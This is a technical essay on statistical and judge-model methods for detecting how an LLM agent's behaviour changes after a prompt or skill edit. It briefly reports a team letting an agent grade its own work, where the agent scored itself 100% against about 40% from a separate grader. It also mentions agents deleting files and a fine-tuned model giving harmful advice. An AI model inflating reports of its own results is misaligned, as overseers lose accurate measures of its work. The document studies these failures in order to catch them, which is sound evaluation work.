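Rauba and colleagues warn that a non-significant result means "no detectable semantic shift" under the chosen similarity measure, and that the full distributions may still differ. In their appendix, for example, three of the eight roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5's answers with one embedding model, but all eight did, including "Act as a doctor", with each of three others. The effect sizes were more informative than the significance results, because even then the child and comedian roles had much larger effects than the medical ones.

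The length of the prompt matters too. In prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect. A one-line instruction may have less effect in a long prompt, or the test may have become less sensitive. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, when a developer changes one line of a long skill, a non-significant result from a few samples doesn't prove that the behavior stayed the same.

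### Is the change larger than a harmless rewording?

With enough samples, almost any edit will produce a statistically significant difference. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and then the same question with "R.A." instead of "RA". The model answered yes 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% with them. (One caption gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not be the only difference.) They drew 168,700 answers to each question, but about 210 each would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size.

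The test is right that the answers changed, but most people would consider the two questions equivalent. Acharyya and colleagues therefore test whether the new wording falls outside the range that harmless rewordings produce. They write a collection of equivalent questions, for instance with "Professor" before the name or "worked as a" instead of "was a". They estimate the yes-rate p̂ⱼ for each sampled rewording and p̂′ for the wording under test, and compute the gap to the nearest rewording:

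$$T=\min_j\,|\hat p_j-\hat p'|$$

If *T* exceeds a threshold, the new wording has an effect that the rewordings don't have. Statisticians call this a test of a *composite null* hypothesis, because the "nothing changed" case covers a set of distributions. The method mostly stopped flagging the dots. It still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and with a large enough budget it also detected a change to "geneticist".

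This is a better question for most prompt edits, but the published method is far too expensive for routine use. The experiment took about 20 million model calls and 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and it cost $200. The method also handles only yes-or-no answers. Its guarantee on false alarms assumes that the rates of yes answers across rewordings are spread evenly over a range, and the paper's data suggest they aren't. The model also ran at a temperature of 1.9, which makes its output unusually random.

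A developer can get a rough version of the same comparison by writing 19 harmless rewordings of the old prompt and measuring how far each one moves the outputs. If the edit were another harmless rewording, it would have only a one-in-20 chance of moving them the farthest. Even four or five rewordings would give some idea of how far a harmless change usually moves the outputs. Someone still has to decide which rewordings are harmless, which is hard for a skill with many interacting instructions.

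### Comparing actions instead of text

An agent's choice of tool often matters more than the wording of its answer. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test tool choice, also to check which model a provider is serving. Each of their 20 test inputs pairs a neutral request with several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event. They run each input 50 times per endpoint, with the tools in random order, and record which tool the model picks, counting "no tool" and "malformed call" as outcomes. For the test, they shuffle labels within each input.

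Their kernel is 1 if two runs on the same input chose the same tool and 0 otherwise. MMD² for one input then reduces to the sum of squared differences between tool frequencies. Here is a made-up example:

| Tool | Old version | New version | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Read file | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Run command | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

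The MMD formula gives the same answer. Two old runs choose the same tool 54% of the time, two new runs 42%, and an old and a new run 44%, so the squared distance is 0.54 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.08.

Whether 0.08 is a large distance depends on the number of trials. With ten trials per version, these frequencies would mean counts of 7, 2 and 1 for one version and 5, 4 and 1 for the other. In that case, 80% of possible shuffles would give a distance at least as large. With 50 trials per version and the same frequencies, only about 4% would.

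AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarm when it compared 36 models with themselves. Gao and colleagues' text test did equally well. The two tests came apart when Wang and colleagues kept the model fixed and added a system prompt. They counted every alarm as a false positive, because the model hadn't changed. For a behavioral diff, the system prompt *is* the edit, so the same data show how readily each test reacts to a change of instructions:

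| Added system prompt | Text test (matching tokens) | Embedding test | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 models flagged | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The tests used different inputs as well as different kernels, and the five models were very small. Still, the pattern makes sense because none of these prompts was about tools. The tool-choice test mostly did not flag them, which suits a developer who cares only about tool choice. The test is nearly useless for finding out whether customers will see different text. AgentProv's low false positive rate of 7%, which Wang and colleagues present as a strength, is largely a result of its insensitivity to prompt edits.

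With 20 inputs, the test distinguished 94% of model pairs using ten trials each, but only 66% using five. Two versions of one skill usually behave much more alike than two different models do, so a behavioral diff will probably need larger samples.

### A fingerprint of the whole run

*AgentAssay* summarizes each run in 14 numbers, which it calls a behavioral fingerprint. They describe how often the agent used each tool and type of action, how many steps it took, how long and complex its output was, whether it hit errors and recovered, and what the run cost. Hotelling's T² test, a version of the *t*-test for several measurements at once, then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions:

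$$T^2=\frac{n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}\,(\bar f_{\text{new}}-\bar f_{\text{old}})^{\top}S^{-1}(\bar f_{\text{new}}-\bar f_{\text{old}})$$

Here *n* is the number of runs of each version, *f̄* is the average fingerprint, and *S* describes how much the 14 numbers normally vary and move together. Dividing by *S* makes one extra step count for more when the agent's number of steps normally varies little. The test compares only averages, so it would miss an edit that makes the agent more erratic without changing its average fingerprint.

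The idea is sensible, but the evidence for its advertised gains is weak. The paper reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect behavioral changes, while pass-or-fail testing had none. But every run passed, and the experiment didn't introduce a known regression. Power is the chance of detecting a real change, so without a known change, the 86% could be detections or false alarms. The paper also gives the figure as 86% in one table but 79% in the accompanying text. Experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation.

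Only some of the claimed cost savings apply to testing a new version. Stopping each test as soon as the evidence was clear cut the number of trials by 78%, from 100 to 22. This technique is standard and valid, but all the runs passed, and an agent whose success rate is close to the threshold would need more trials. The "100%" saving comes from analyzing stored runs instead of making new ones. A theorem in the paper states that this can't work for a new version, which has no stored runs. A developer can reuse runs of the old version, but this saves at most about half the cost and risks the drift described in an earlier section.

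Such a fingerprint is worth testing first on two sets of outputs from the same version. If it raises an alarm much more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, its alarms after an edit are very weak evidence of a change.

### Finding the inputs where outputs differ

An overall *p*-value doesn't show which requests the edit affected. With a dozen inputs, a developer can sort them by the distance between the two versions' outputs. With thousands of requests and one output for each, individual distances are too noisy, and it makes more sense to look for groups of similar requests whose outputs changed in a similar way.

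*PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) compares two models by which combinations of request and output are common for each. Its kernel multiplies the similarity of two requests by the similarity of their outputs, so a pair of records scores high only if both are similar. The method uses these scores to build a matrix for each model that captures the common combinations, then subtracts one matrix from the other. The leading eigenvectors of the difference, the directions in which it is largest, point to combinations that are common for one model and rare for the other. Each record gets a score along each direction, and a person can read the top-scoring records.

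In one comparison on trivia, this turned up a group of questions about which actor played a role. In the examples shown, Qwen3 answered "Morgan Freeman" every time, while Gemma3 gave a different name for each question. In another group, about US presidents, Qwen3 usually answered "Franklin D. Roosevelt". An average score might show that Qwen3 was doing worse, but not that it kept repeating one name. Lotfian and colleagues also report that the method recovers differences they planted, without sampling each prompt repeatedly.

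The method was used to compare models, but mathematically it could also compare versions of a prompt. The main risk is that it always returns some leading direction, even if the edit did nothing, because random variation also creates a difference between the matrices. Before drawing conclusions from a group, a developer should shuffle the version labels within each request and check that the eigenvalue from the true labels is larger than those from the shuffled labels.

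### Small distances can hide important changes

Embeddings are poor at registering negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a sentence about funding gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so reversing the meaning moved the embedding less than adding "very well" did. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most of the general-purpose embeddings tested failed to place a headline clearly closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), this happens because embedding methods learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. Extra training on synthetic examples of negation reduced the problem.

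A permutation test can detect a change even when the old and new outputs have a similarity of 0.98. If an agent always wrote exactly "All tests pass" under the old version and "Not all tests pass" under the new one, the test would find the difference easily because nothing else would vary. In practice, the wording varies from run to run, and that variation can move the embeddings more than the negation does. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models that embed both images and text, the word "not" shifts the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the usual similarity calculation makes poor use of that shift. A kernel designed to be sensitive to that direction might do better.

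These studies tested negation, not numbers or file paths, but a test could also miss a single changed digit in a long report. A kernel that compares only tool names will always miss changes in the arguments of a tool call. It would count deleting a temporary folder and deleting the whole repository as the same "run command" action. A developer can fix this by splitting the category, for example into commands that delete files inside a temporary folder and commands that delete anything else.

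Rare changes are harder to detect because these distances weight a change by how often it happens, not by how much harm it does. Suppose an edit makes an agent delete source files in 1% of runs, changing the tool frequencies from 0.70/0.30/0 to 0.69/0.30/0.01. The squared distance is 0.0002, which is 400 times smaller than in the tool example above. An edit that only adds a friendly greeting to every answer could easily produce a much larger distance and a tiny *p*-value.

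If the new version makes the agent delete source files in 1% of trials, there is a 61% chance that 50 trials will include no deletions. Seeing at least one with 95% probability takes about 300 trials. A significant result requires about six deletions under the new version and none under the old one, which takes around 600 trials per version on average. A single deletion is enough reason to read the trajectory and look again at the edit, without waiting for a significant result.

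## What does a judge model notice when it reads both outputs?

A judge model can describe in words how two outputs differ, which a statistical test can't do. It reliably notices large differences in content, but it also reacts to things that shouldn't matter, such as which output came first or which one displays its sources. A careful procedure reduces these errors, but the developer still needs to measure the errors that remain before trusting the verdicts.

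The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Show the judge the request and one output from each version, labeled A and B, with no hint about which version is new.
2. Ask the question, and allow "tie" or "no difference" as an answer.
3. Ask again with A and B swapped.
4. Accept the verdict if it favors the same output both times. Otherwise, count a tie and log the disagreement.

skilldiff, a small open-source tool from 2026, compares agent runs in roughly this way, though the swap is optional. It also declares a tie without calling the judge if two runs have the same final output and the same number of steps. That saves money, but it would miss a run in which the agent edited a source file where the other run only read it.

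### "Which is better?" and "What differs?"

Asking a judge which output is better and asking it what differs can lead to very different conclusions about an edit. Suppose an edit makes the agent group release notes by topic instead of by date, and readers don't care either way. Over 100 pairs, a judge asked which notes are better might pick each version 50 times, as if the edit had done nothing. If asked what differs, it would probably mention the grouping almost every time.

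The opposite can happen too. An edit that makes the agent careless might cause a wrong date in one pair, a missing change in another and a broken link in a third. The old version would then keep winning even though no single difference recurs across the pairs.

The second question is easier to score when it names a behavior. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses a judge to check hypotheses about how two models differ. The judge reads a pair of responses in random order and picks the one that shows the named behavior more strongly, or answers "neither". The judge isn't told which answer the hypothesis predicts. The same prompt would work for comparing two versions of a skill.

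### Comparing outputs or scoring them separately

The judge can also score each output on its own against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tried both methods with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers that already had reference scores. Separate scores from 0 to 100 tied on 59.8% of pairs, largely because the judge used only about 20 different values. Direct comparison tied on 3.9%. Picking the answer with the higher separate score achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect picking would have achieved over random choice, while direct comparison achieved 61%. (In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, so the task was easier than it sounds.)

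Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found an advantage for separate scoring. When they rewrote a judge's less-preferred answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, the preference reversed in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. When both answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, while separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. The judges were older open-weight models.

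Direct comparison may make a judge more sensitive to every difference, relevant or not, which would explain these results. Separate scores may be steadier partly because they are coarse, since a judge that gives most answers an 8 will rarely change its preference for any reason. For two versions of one skill, direct comparison is probably better at finding small differences in quality. Separate scoring is safer when the requirements are firm and the edit also changes the tone or format, but the order of the rubric's options can affect its results. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), listing the options in a fixed order instead of a balanced mix of orders changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases, even with the least biased judge.

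A rubric also depends on what its author knows. In BuidlGuidl's *Evaluating agent skills*, a first-hand account by developers of a blockchain toolkit, an agent wrote the checklist for a skill about ERC-20 tokens, and the skill seemed to raise the score by only five points. A colleague with years of experience then read the code and pointed out improvements that were missing from the checklist. The team added them and tested again. The agent met two of the new items in all three runs with the skill and in none without it.

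The same team once let the agent grade its own work to save time. Without the skills, the agent had averaged 40% on four tasks under a separate grader. It now gave itself 100% in every run, which left no room for the skills to show an improvement. The agent had also seen the checklist before it started, so the perfect scores could have come from lenient grading, from working to the checklist, or from both. When the team went back to a separate grader and hid the checklist from the agent, the averages were 42% without the skills and 97% with them.

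### Order and repetition

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 news articles. Four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs.

The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever came second on 1%. With the article below them, it favored the second position. Judges favored the position next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

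Allowing ties made the judges less consistent in six of those eight combinations. The table shows how often the two orders led to different verdicts, including a tie in only one of them:

| Judge and position of the article | Forced choice | Ties allowed | Ties allowed, after a written analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, above | 53.2% | 69.8% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, below | 32.7% | 30.8% | 13.0% |
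| GPT-5-mini, above | 27.1% | 39.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, below | 48.6% | 57.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, above | 25.2% | 38.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, below | 23.7% | 31.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, above | 28.0% | 37.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, below | 45.9% | 42.8% | 36.4% |

For the last column, the judge first wrote an analysis of the summaries and then compared them on four criteria separately. This beat forced choice in every row but one, but it produced a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the others were ties. The study had no human labels, so we can't tell whether those ties were correct.

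Some newer judges have much less order bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. On chatbot answers, the gap was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. These gaps may not hold on other tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on chatbot answers, but on a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once.

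Asking the same question again doesn't reveal this problem. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges that Norman and colleagues tested because it kept making the same mistake. Repeats do help with random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI judges compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. The answers were shown in random order, so some of this was order bias. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time.

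### Length, citations and the judge's own style

An edit to a skill often changes the length of its outputs. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, even though winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When the researchers held lengths nearly equal, the figure fell to 57%. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a longer summary can contain more information. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges, but their pairs probably differed more in quality, so length would have mattered less.

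In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested newer judges on pairs of answers with the same content. An answer padded with empty words lost at least 92% of the time. When they added source labels and a citation block that repeated evidence already in the answer, GPT-5.5 preferred that answer 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. Claude and DeepSeek declared ties on nearly all the rest. An edit that only tells an agent to list its sources could therefore look like a big improvement.

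Telling the judge to ignore presentation worked, but it could hide real differences. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one had a gap in its reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With a plain prompt, Claude chose the complete answer every time. When told to judge correctness first and use the reasoning only as a tiebreaker, it chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and otherwise declared a tie. The rate returned to 100% when the judge first converted each answer into a fixed list of facts, reasoning steps and gaps, and then compared the lists. This method cost more than five times as much as a single call.

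Judges also tend to favor their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names made very little difference. This is less of a problem when one model produces both outputs, because both benefit. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that self-preference is related to how predictable the judge finds a text, so a judge could favor an edit just because it makes the agent write more like the judge.

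### Calibrating a judge

Before relying on a judge, a developer can test it on three kinds of pairs.

**Identical pairs.** Any preference between two copies of the same text is a false alarm. Current judges mostly pass this test, but it is too easy. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 40 pairs of identical answers, and each judge declared a tie every time. On pairs that met the same requirements in different words, the judges named a winner in 26%, 99% and 100% of comparisons. A stricter prompt reduced the 26% to zero, but it also lowered that judge's success at spotting an answer that met one more requirement from 94% to 50%. Comparing outputs from two runs of the same version is a more realistic test, because the wording varies as it does in ordinary use.

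A developer can test a judge by planting a known fault in one output and checking whether the judge finds it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted 300 faults in correct runs of a scripted customer-support agent, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. For 200 of them, the agent's final reply stayed the same. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. The detection rate on faulty runs is therefore meaningful only when compared with the rate on their clean counterparts.

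When the same 14-billion-parameter model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But it rarely noticed an invented promise in the final reply. An 8-billion-parameter model flagged every clean run. These runs had about six steps, and longer runs are harder to judge. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long computer-use tasks, found that a judge has to select the relevant evidence as well as interpret it, and that giving it more tools doesn't always help. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges of agent runs may favor longer runs and overlook wrong arguments in tool calls.

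**Human-labeled pairs** show whether the judge's preferences match those of the people who will use the output. The pairs should come from the developer's own task, because judges' rankings vary between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on one of Norman and colleagues' benchmarks and twentieth on another. The labels should also cover both versions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates depend on the runs it reads, so an edit that makes runs longer could change those rates.

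### A judge with a 10% false-alarm rate

Suppose a judge reports a difference in 10% of identical pairs, and a developer runs it on 200 pairs of old and new outputs. If the edit changed nothing and the error rate stayed the same, the judge would still report about 20 differences. It would report 26 or more by chance about one time in ten, so 26 reports would be weak evidence of a change.

Now suppose it reports 50. Let *r* be the share of pairs with a reported difference, α the false-alarm rate and *s* the share of real differences that the judge catches, which planted differences can estimate. The share of pairs that really differ is then roughly

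$$\hat d=\frac{r-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

With *r* = 0.25, α = 0.10 and *s* = 0.80, this gives 0.21, or about 43 pairs. The judge caught about 34 of them. Its other 16 reports, nearly a third of the examples the developer would read, were false. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar correction for judges that mark answers right or wrong.

The result depends heavily on α. If the 10% came from 5 false alarms in 50 identical pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%, or 7 to 44 false reports in 200 pairs. If comparing a version with itself also produced reports in 25% of pairs, the 50 reports would be no evidence of a change.

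### What a judge misses

A judge can't check facts that are missing from the text it's given. If it reads only the release notes, it can't check whether a listed change was merged, or whether the agent altered source code along the way (a later section covers such side effects). Adding the list of merged pull requests to the judge's prompt fixes the first problem. A record of the agent's steps helps with the second only if it includes the relevant action.

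A judge that reads one pair at a time also can't detect a small change in how often something happens. Suppose the old version leaves out a merged change in 10% of its release notes and the new version in 15%. In 200 pairs, about 27 would show the omission only under the new version and 17 only under the old one. Even if the judge got every pair right, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of about 0.17. A judge with a 10% false-alarm rate would also report about 16 false differences among the other 156 pairs. A script could compare the notes with the list of merged changes for a thousand runs of each version, and the only cost would be the runs. That would probably be enough to detect the increase.

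## Can a model describe how behavior changed across many runs?

A language model can read hundreds of pairs of outputs and propose general statements such as "the new version asks for confirmation more often". Some of these statements will describe chance patterns in the outputs the model read, yet sound as convincing as the true ones, so a developer has to test each statement on outputs the model had not read when it proposed it.

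The usual pipeline has six steps:

1. Run both versions on the same inputs and set some of the inputs aside. If an input has several trials, keep them all on the same side of the split, because they resemble each other.
2. For each remaining input, show a model the two outputs and ask it to list the differences.
3. Replace the version names with a neutral placeholder, then group similar differences by their embeddings. "The new version asks before deleting" and "the old version asks before deleting" then end up in the same group.
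4. Have a model turn each group into one hypothesis that someone could check. The majority of the differences in the group decide which version it names.
5. Give the hypothesis and the outputs from the set-aside inputs to graders, either people or models, who don't know which version wrote which output.
6. Compare the grades for the two versions, and correct for the number of hypotheses.

Step 5 checks whether a reported difference comes from the edit or from chance. Even if the edit did nothing, 20 old outputs and 20 new ones would differ in some ways, and a model told to find differences would report them. Testing a hypothesis on the same outputs would only find the same chance difference again.

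### Where the method comes from

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents an early system of this kind. GPT-3 read five samples from each of two text collections and completed a sentence about how they differ. A second model then ranked about 60 candidate descriptions by checking each on 400 random pairs of samples. On 54 classification datasets with human-written descriptions, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this check closely matched the human description for only 4. Adding a checking model trained for the task raised that to 17, and also training the GPT-3 that wrote the descriptions raised it to 33. The best system, with a larger GPT-3, matched 41.

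The next version let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 found the planted difference between synthetic collections 8% of the time without a validation step and 27% with one. On real collections, the system produced 3,296 discoveries that passed its automated check. The researchers picked 21 for human graders to test on fresh samples, partly because they looked likely to reach significance, and 13 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. One was that reviews of an airline's low-cost subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often. The other eight may have failed only because the samples were small, but passing the model's check clearly wasn't enough to establish that a difference was real.

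*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to pairs of language models. GPT-4o proposes traits on which two models' answers differ, such as formal versus friendly, and two judge models score each pair of answers in both orders. The system drops traits on which the judges hardly agree or the models hardly differ. It then looks for new traits in the pairs where the remaining traits fail to show which model wrote which answer. In a test on answers to real users, the system used its traits to identify which answer came from Llama 3 70B and which from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus about 80% of the time, compared with 72% using ten traits that GPT-4o had listed in advance. Llama's answers were funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics than the other models' answers.

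Dunlap and colleagues warn that repeated runs of VibeCheck can produce different traits. A developer could run the discovery steps two or three times and test every trait found, as long as the correction in step 6 accounts for all of them.

### Two pipelines on the same outputs

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares a pipeline much like the one above with one based on a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as the syntax of a table. The second pipeline feeds both sets of outputs to a separate "reader" model and looks for features that are active in more of one set's outputs than the other's. A language model then describes those features.

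The study compared models, but its method also applies to prompts and skills because both pipelines need only the requests and the outputs.

Each pipeline worked from answers to 1,000 real chatbot requests, and the researchers tested its hypotheses on 500 others. The judge, described in the previous section, picked one answer in each pair or replied "neither". Let *n₊* be the number of pairs in which it picked the model that the hypothesis names, and *n₋* the number in which it picked the other. Over *n* pairs,

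$$\text{frequency}=\frac{n_+ + n_-}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Frequency measures how often the behavior comes up, and accuracy how reliably the hypothesis then names the right model. Here are some results from the pipeline without the autoencoder:

| Comparison | Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model, before and after training on risky financial advice | The trained model gives shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
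| Same | It makes up facts more often | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| Same | It gives harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | The newer one uses more tables | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Same | It structures answers with headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% |

Combining the two measures into one score would hide large differences between hypotheses. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right gives the new version a lead of 10% of all pairs. So does one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. With 500 pairs, the first is right 50 times out of 50, which would essentially never happen by chance. The second is right 275 times out of 500, which has a *p*-value of about 0.025.

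The two pipelines performed about equally well. Both averaged above 87% accuracy on the Qwen comparison and on another with a specially trained Gemma model. On the Gemini releases, the autoencoder pipeline averaged 72.3% and the simpler one 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A modest prompt edit is probably more like the Gemini comparison, so many of the resulting hypotheses would be weak.

The two pipelines described the same changes at different levels. For the Gemini tables, the simpler pipeline mentioned organized information, while the autoencoder pipeline mentioned pipe and hyphen characters. Only the simpler one reported that the trained Qwen model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The researchers checked the table hypothesis with a text search, which found tables in 0.7% of the older release's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's. After a model has identified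 a change like this, counting it with a script is cheaper and more reliable than using a judge.

### When only the prompt differs

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) includes a test closer to a prompt edit, comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with and without an instruction to adopt a persona. For each of 36 personas, GPT-5 read 20 pairs of answers on each of 35 unrelated topics and wrote one hypothesis per topic. Another model then read a hypothesis with one new answer at a time and scored, from 0 to 100, which version the answer seemed to come from.

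On average, 34.6 of 35 hypotheses passed the blind test. Only about 65% named the persona, though at least one did in every run. The others described a related trait and still distinguished the versions well, so a hypothesis can pass the test without describing what the edit asked for.

A persona is easy to detect because it changes nearly every answer. The change was subtler in a model trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about values and personality, none of 135 hypotheses passed, which suggests that false alarms are rare. When the model completed sentences from Wikipedia, about 10 of 50 passed. It tended to leave blanks or give vague and incorrect answers, though the effect was small. A developer who tried only the first set of prompts would have missed this.

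Pope and colleagues also found that hypotheses tended to combine several claims, because each extra clue helps a grader guess the version. A hypothesis that the new version is terser, more cautious and worse at arithmetic may pass even if only the claim about terseness is true. It is better to test each claim as a separate hypothesis. The 2022 system avoided the problem by cutting each description off at the first comma or full stop.

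### Testing one hypothesis, then twenty

Suppose the hypothesis is that the new version asks for confirmation more often. A developer takes 100 fresh outputs from each version, on separate requests drawn at random from one pool. Graders find a request for confirmation in 34 of the new outputs and 18 of the old ones. The overall rate is 26%, so the usual test for two proportions gives

$$z=\frac{0.34-0.18}{\sqrt{0.26\times0.74\times\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}}\approx2.58$$

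and a two-sided *p*-value of 0.0099. (If both versions had answered the same requests, McNemar's test would be the right one.) A 95% interval for the increase runs from about 4 to 28 points. If this was the only hypothesis, it is good evidence of a change, though the size is uncertain.

Now suppose it was one of 20. If all 20 were false and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would have a *p*-value this low is 1 − (1 − 0.0099)²⁰, or about 18%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests, which here gives 0.20, and that is not significant.

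The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, mentioned in an earlier section, is less strict. The developer sorts the *M* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *i* for which

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{M}\,q$$

and keeps that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Here *q* is the share of false findings that the developer will tolerate on average. With *M* = 20 and *q* = 0.05, the verdict on the confirmation hypothesis depends on the other 19:

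| The other 19 *p*-values | Its rank | Its threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All above 0.05 | 1 | 0.0025 | Drop |
| Five below 0.001, the rest above 0.05 | 6 | 0.015 | Keep |

The same 34 and 18 lead to different verdicts because the other findings matter too. If five other changes are clearly real, the edit evidently had an effect, and one doubtful finding among six is a tolerable risk. If nothing else changed, the best of 20 guesses looks much more like luck.

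A dropped hypothesis may still be true. If the developer tests only that hypothesis on another 100 fresh outputs per version, the new *p*-value needs no correction. But *M* must include every tested hypothesis. If a model proposed 200 and the developer tested them all but reported only the best 20, *M* is 200.

Testing more hypotheses also requires more grading. Pope and colleagues calculate that if only one of 135 hypotheses is true, 80 graded answers can confirm it only if a random pair of answers, one from each model, would be scored in the right order at least 72% of the time. With 400 graded answers, 60% is enough. A developer with a limited budget may do better to test ten specific hypotheses thoroughly than to spread the grading across a hundred vague ones.

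### Reading whole trajectories

An agent's trajectory can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a few hundred trajectories won't fit into a model's context. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) divides the work among several agents. "Scouts" read a sample of trajectories and propose hypotheses. Each "Investigator" takes one hypothesis, has a model extract the relevant facts from every trajectory, and compares groups with ordinary code. The system's report includes only confirmed hypotheses, with counts and references to specific trajectories.

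In one example, the system examined an agent's wrong answers to expert-level exam questions. Of 112 wrong answers that involved Python, 94 came from code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. An engineer reading a few runs might notice this once or twice without realizing how common it was.

Manglik and colleagues mention comparing prompt versions as a use for the system, but in their main experiments they used it to diagnose failures. The Investigators also test each hypothesis on the same trajectories they used to form it, so someone comparing two versions should hold some trajectories back for a final check.

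To see whether the reports were useful, the researchers asked professional engineers to improve an agent's harness within a fixed time. Half received an Insights Generator report. The others received one from Claude Code, which had used several subagents but not Insights Generator's tools for processing trajectories. The engineers didn't know which system had written their report.

| Held-out tasks | Original agent | With the Claude Code report | With the Insights Generator report | *p*, between reports |
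|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets (6 engineers per group) | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% | 0.016 |
| Long professional tasks (8 per group) | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% | 0.053 |

The spreadsheet result is impressive, but everyone in a group read the same report, so one unusually good report could explain it. On the professional tasks, the gain over the original agent is one or two tasks out of 144.

Every engineer had a report, so we can't tell from the study how much having one helps. An automated version of the experiment, in which a coding agent revised the harness over several rounds, did compare results with and without reports. On the spreadsheet tasks, the success rate rose from a little over 40% to 84% with Insights Generator reports, and to 78% with no report and no trajectories. Most of the gain therefore came from a capable agent rewriting the harness. In one of the two trials, the reports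 made no difference.

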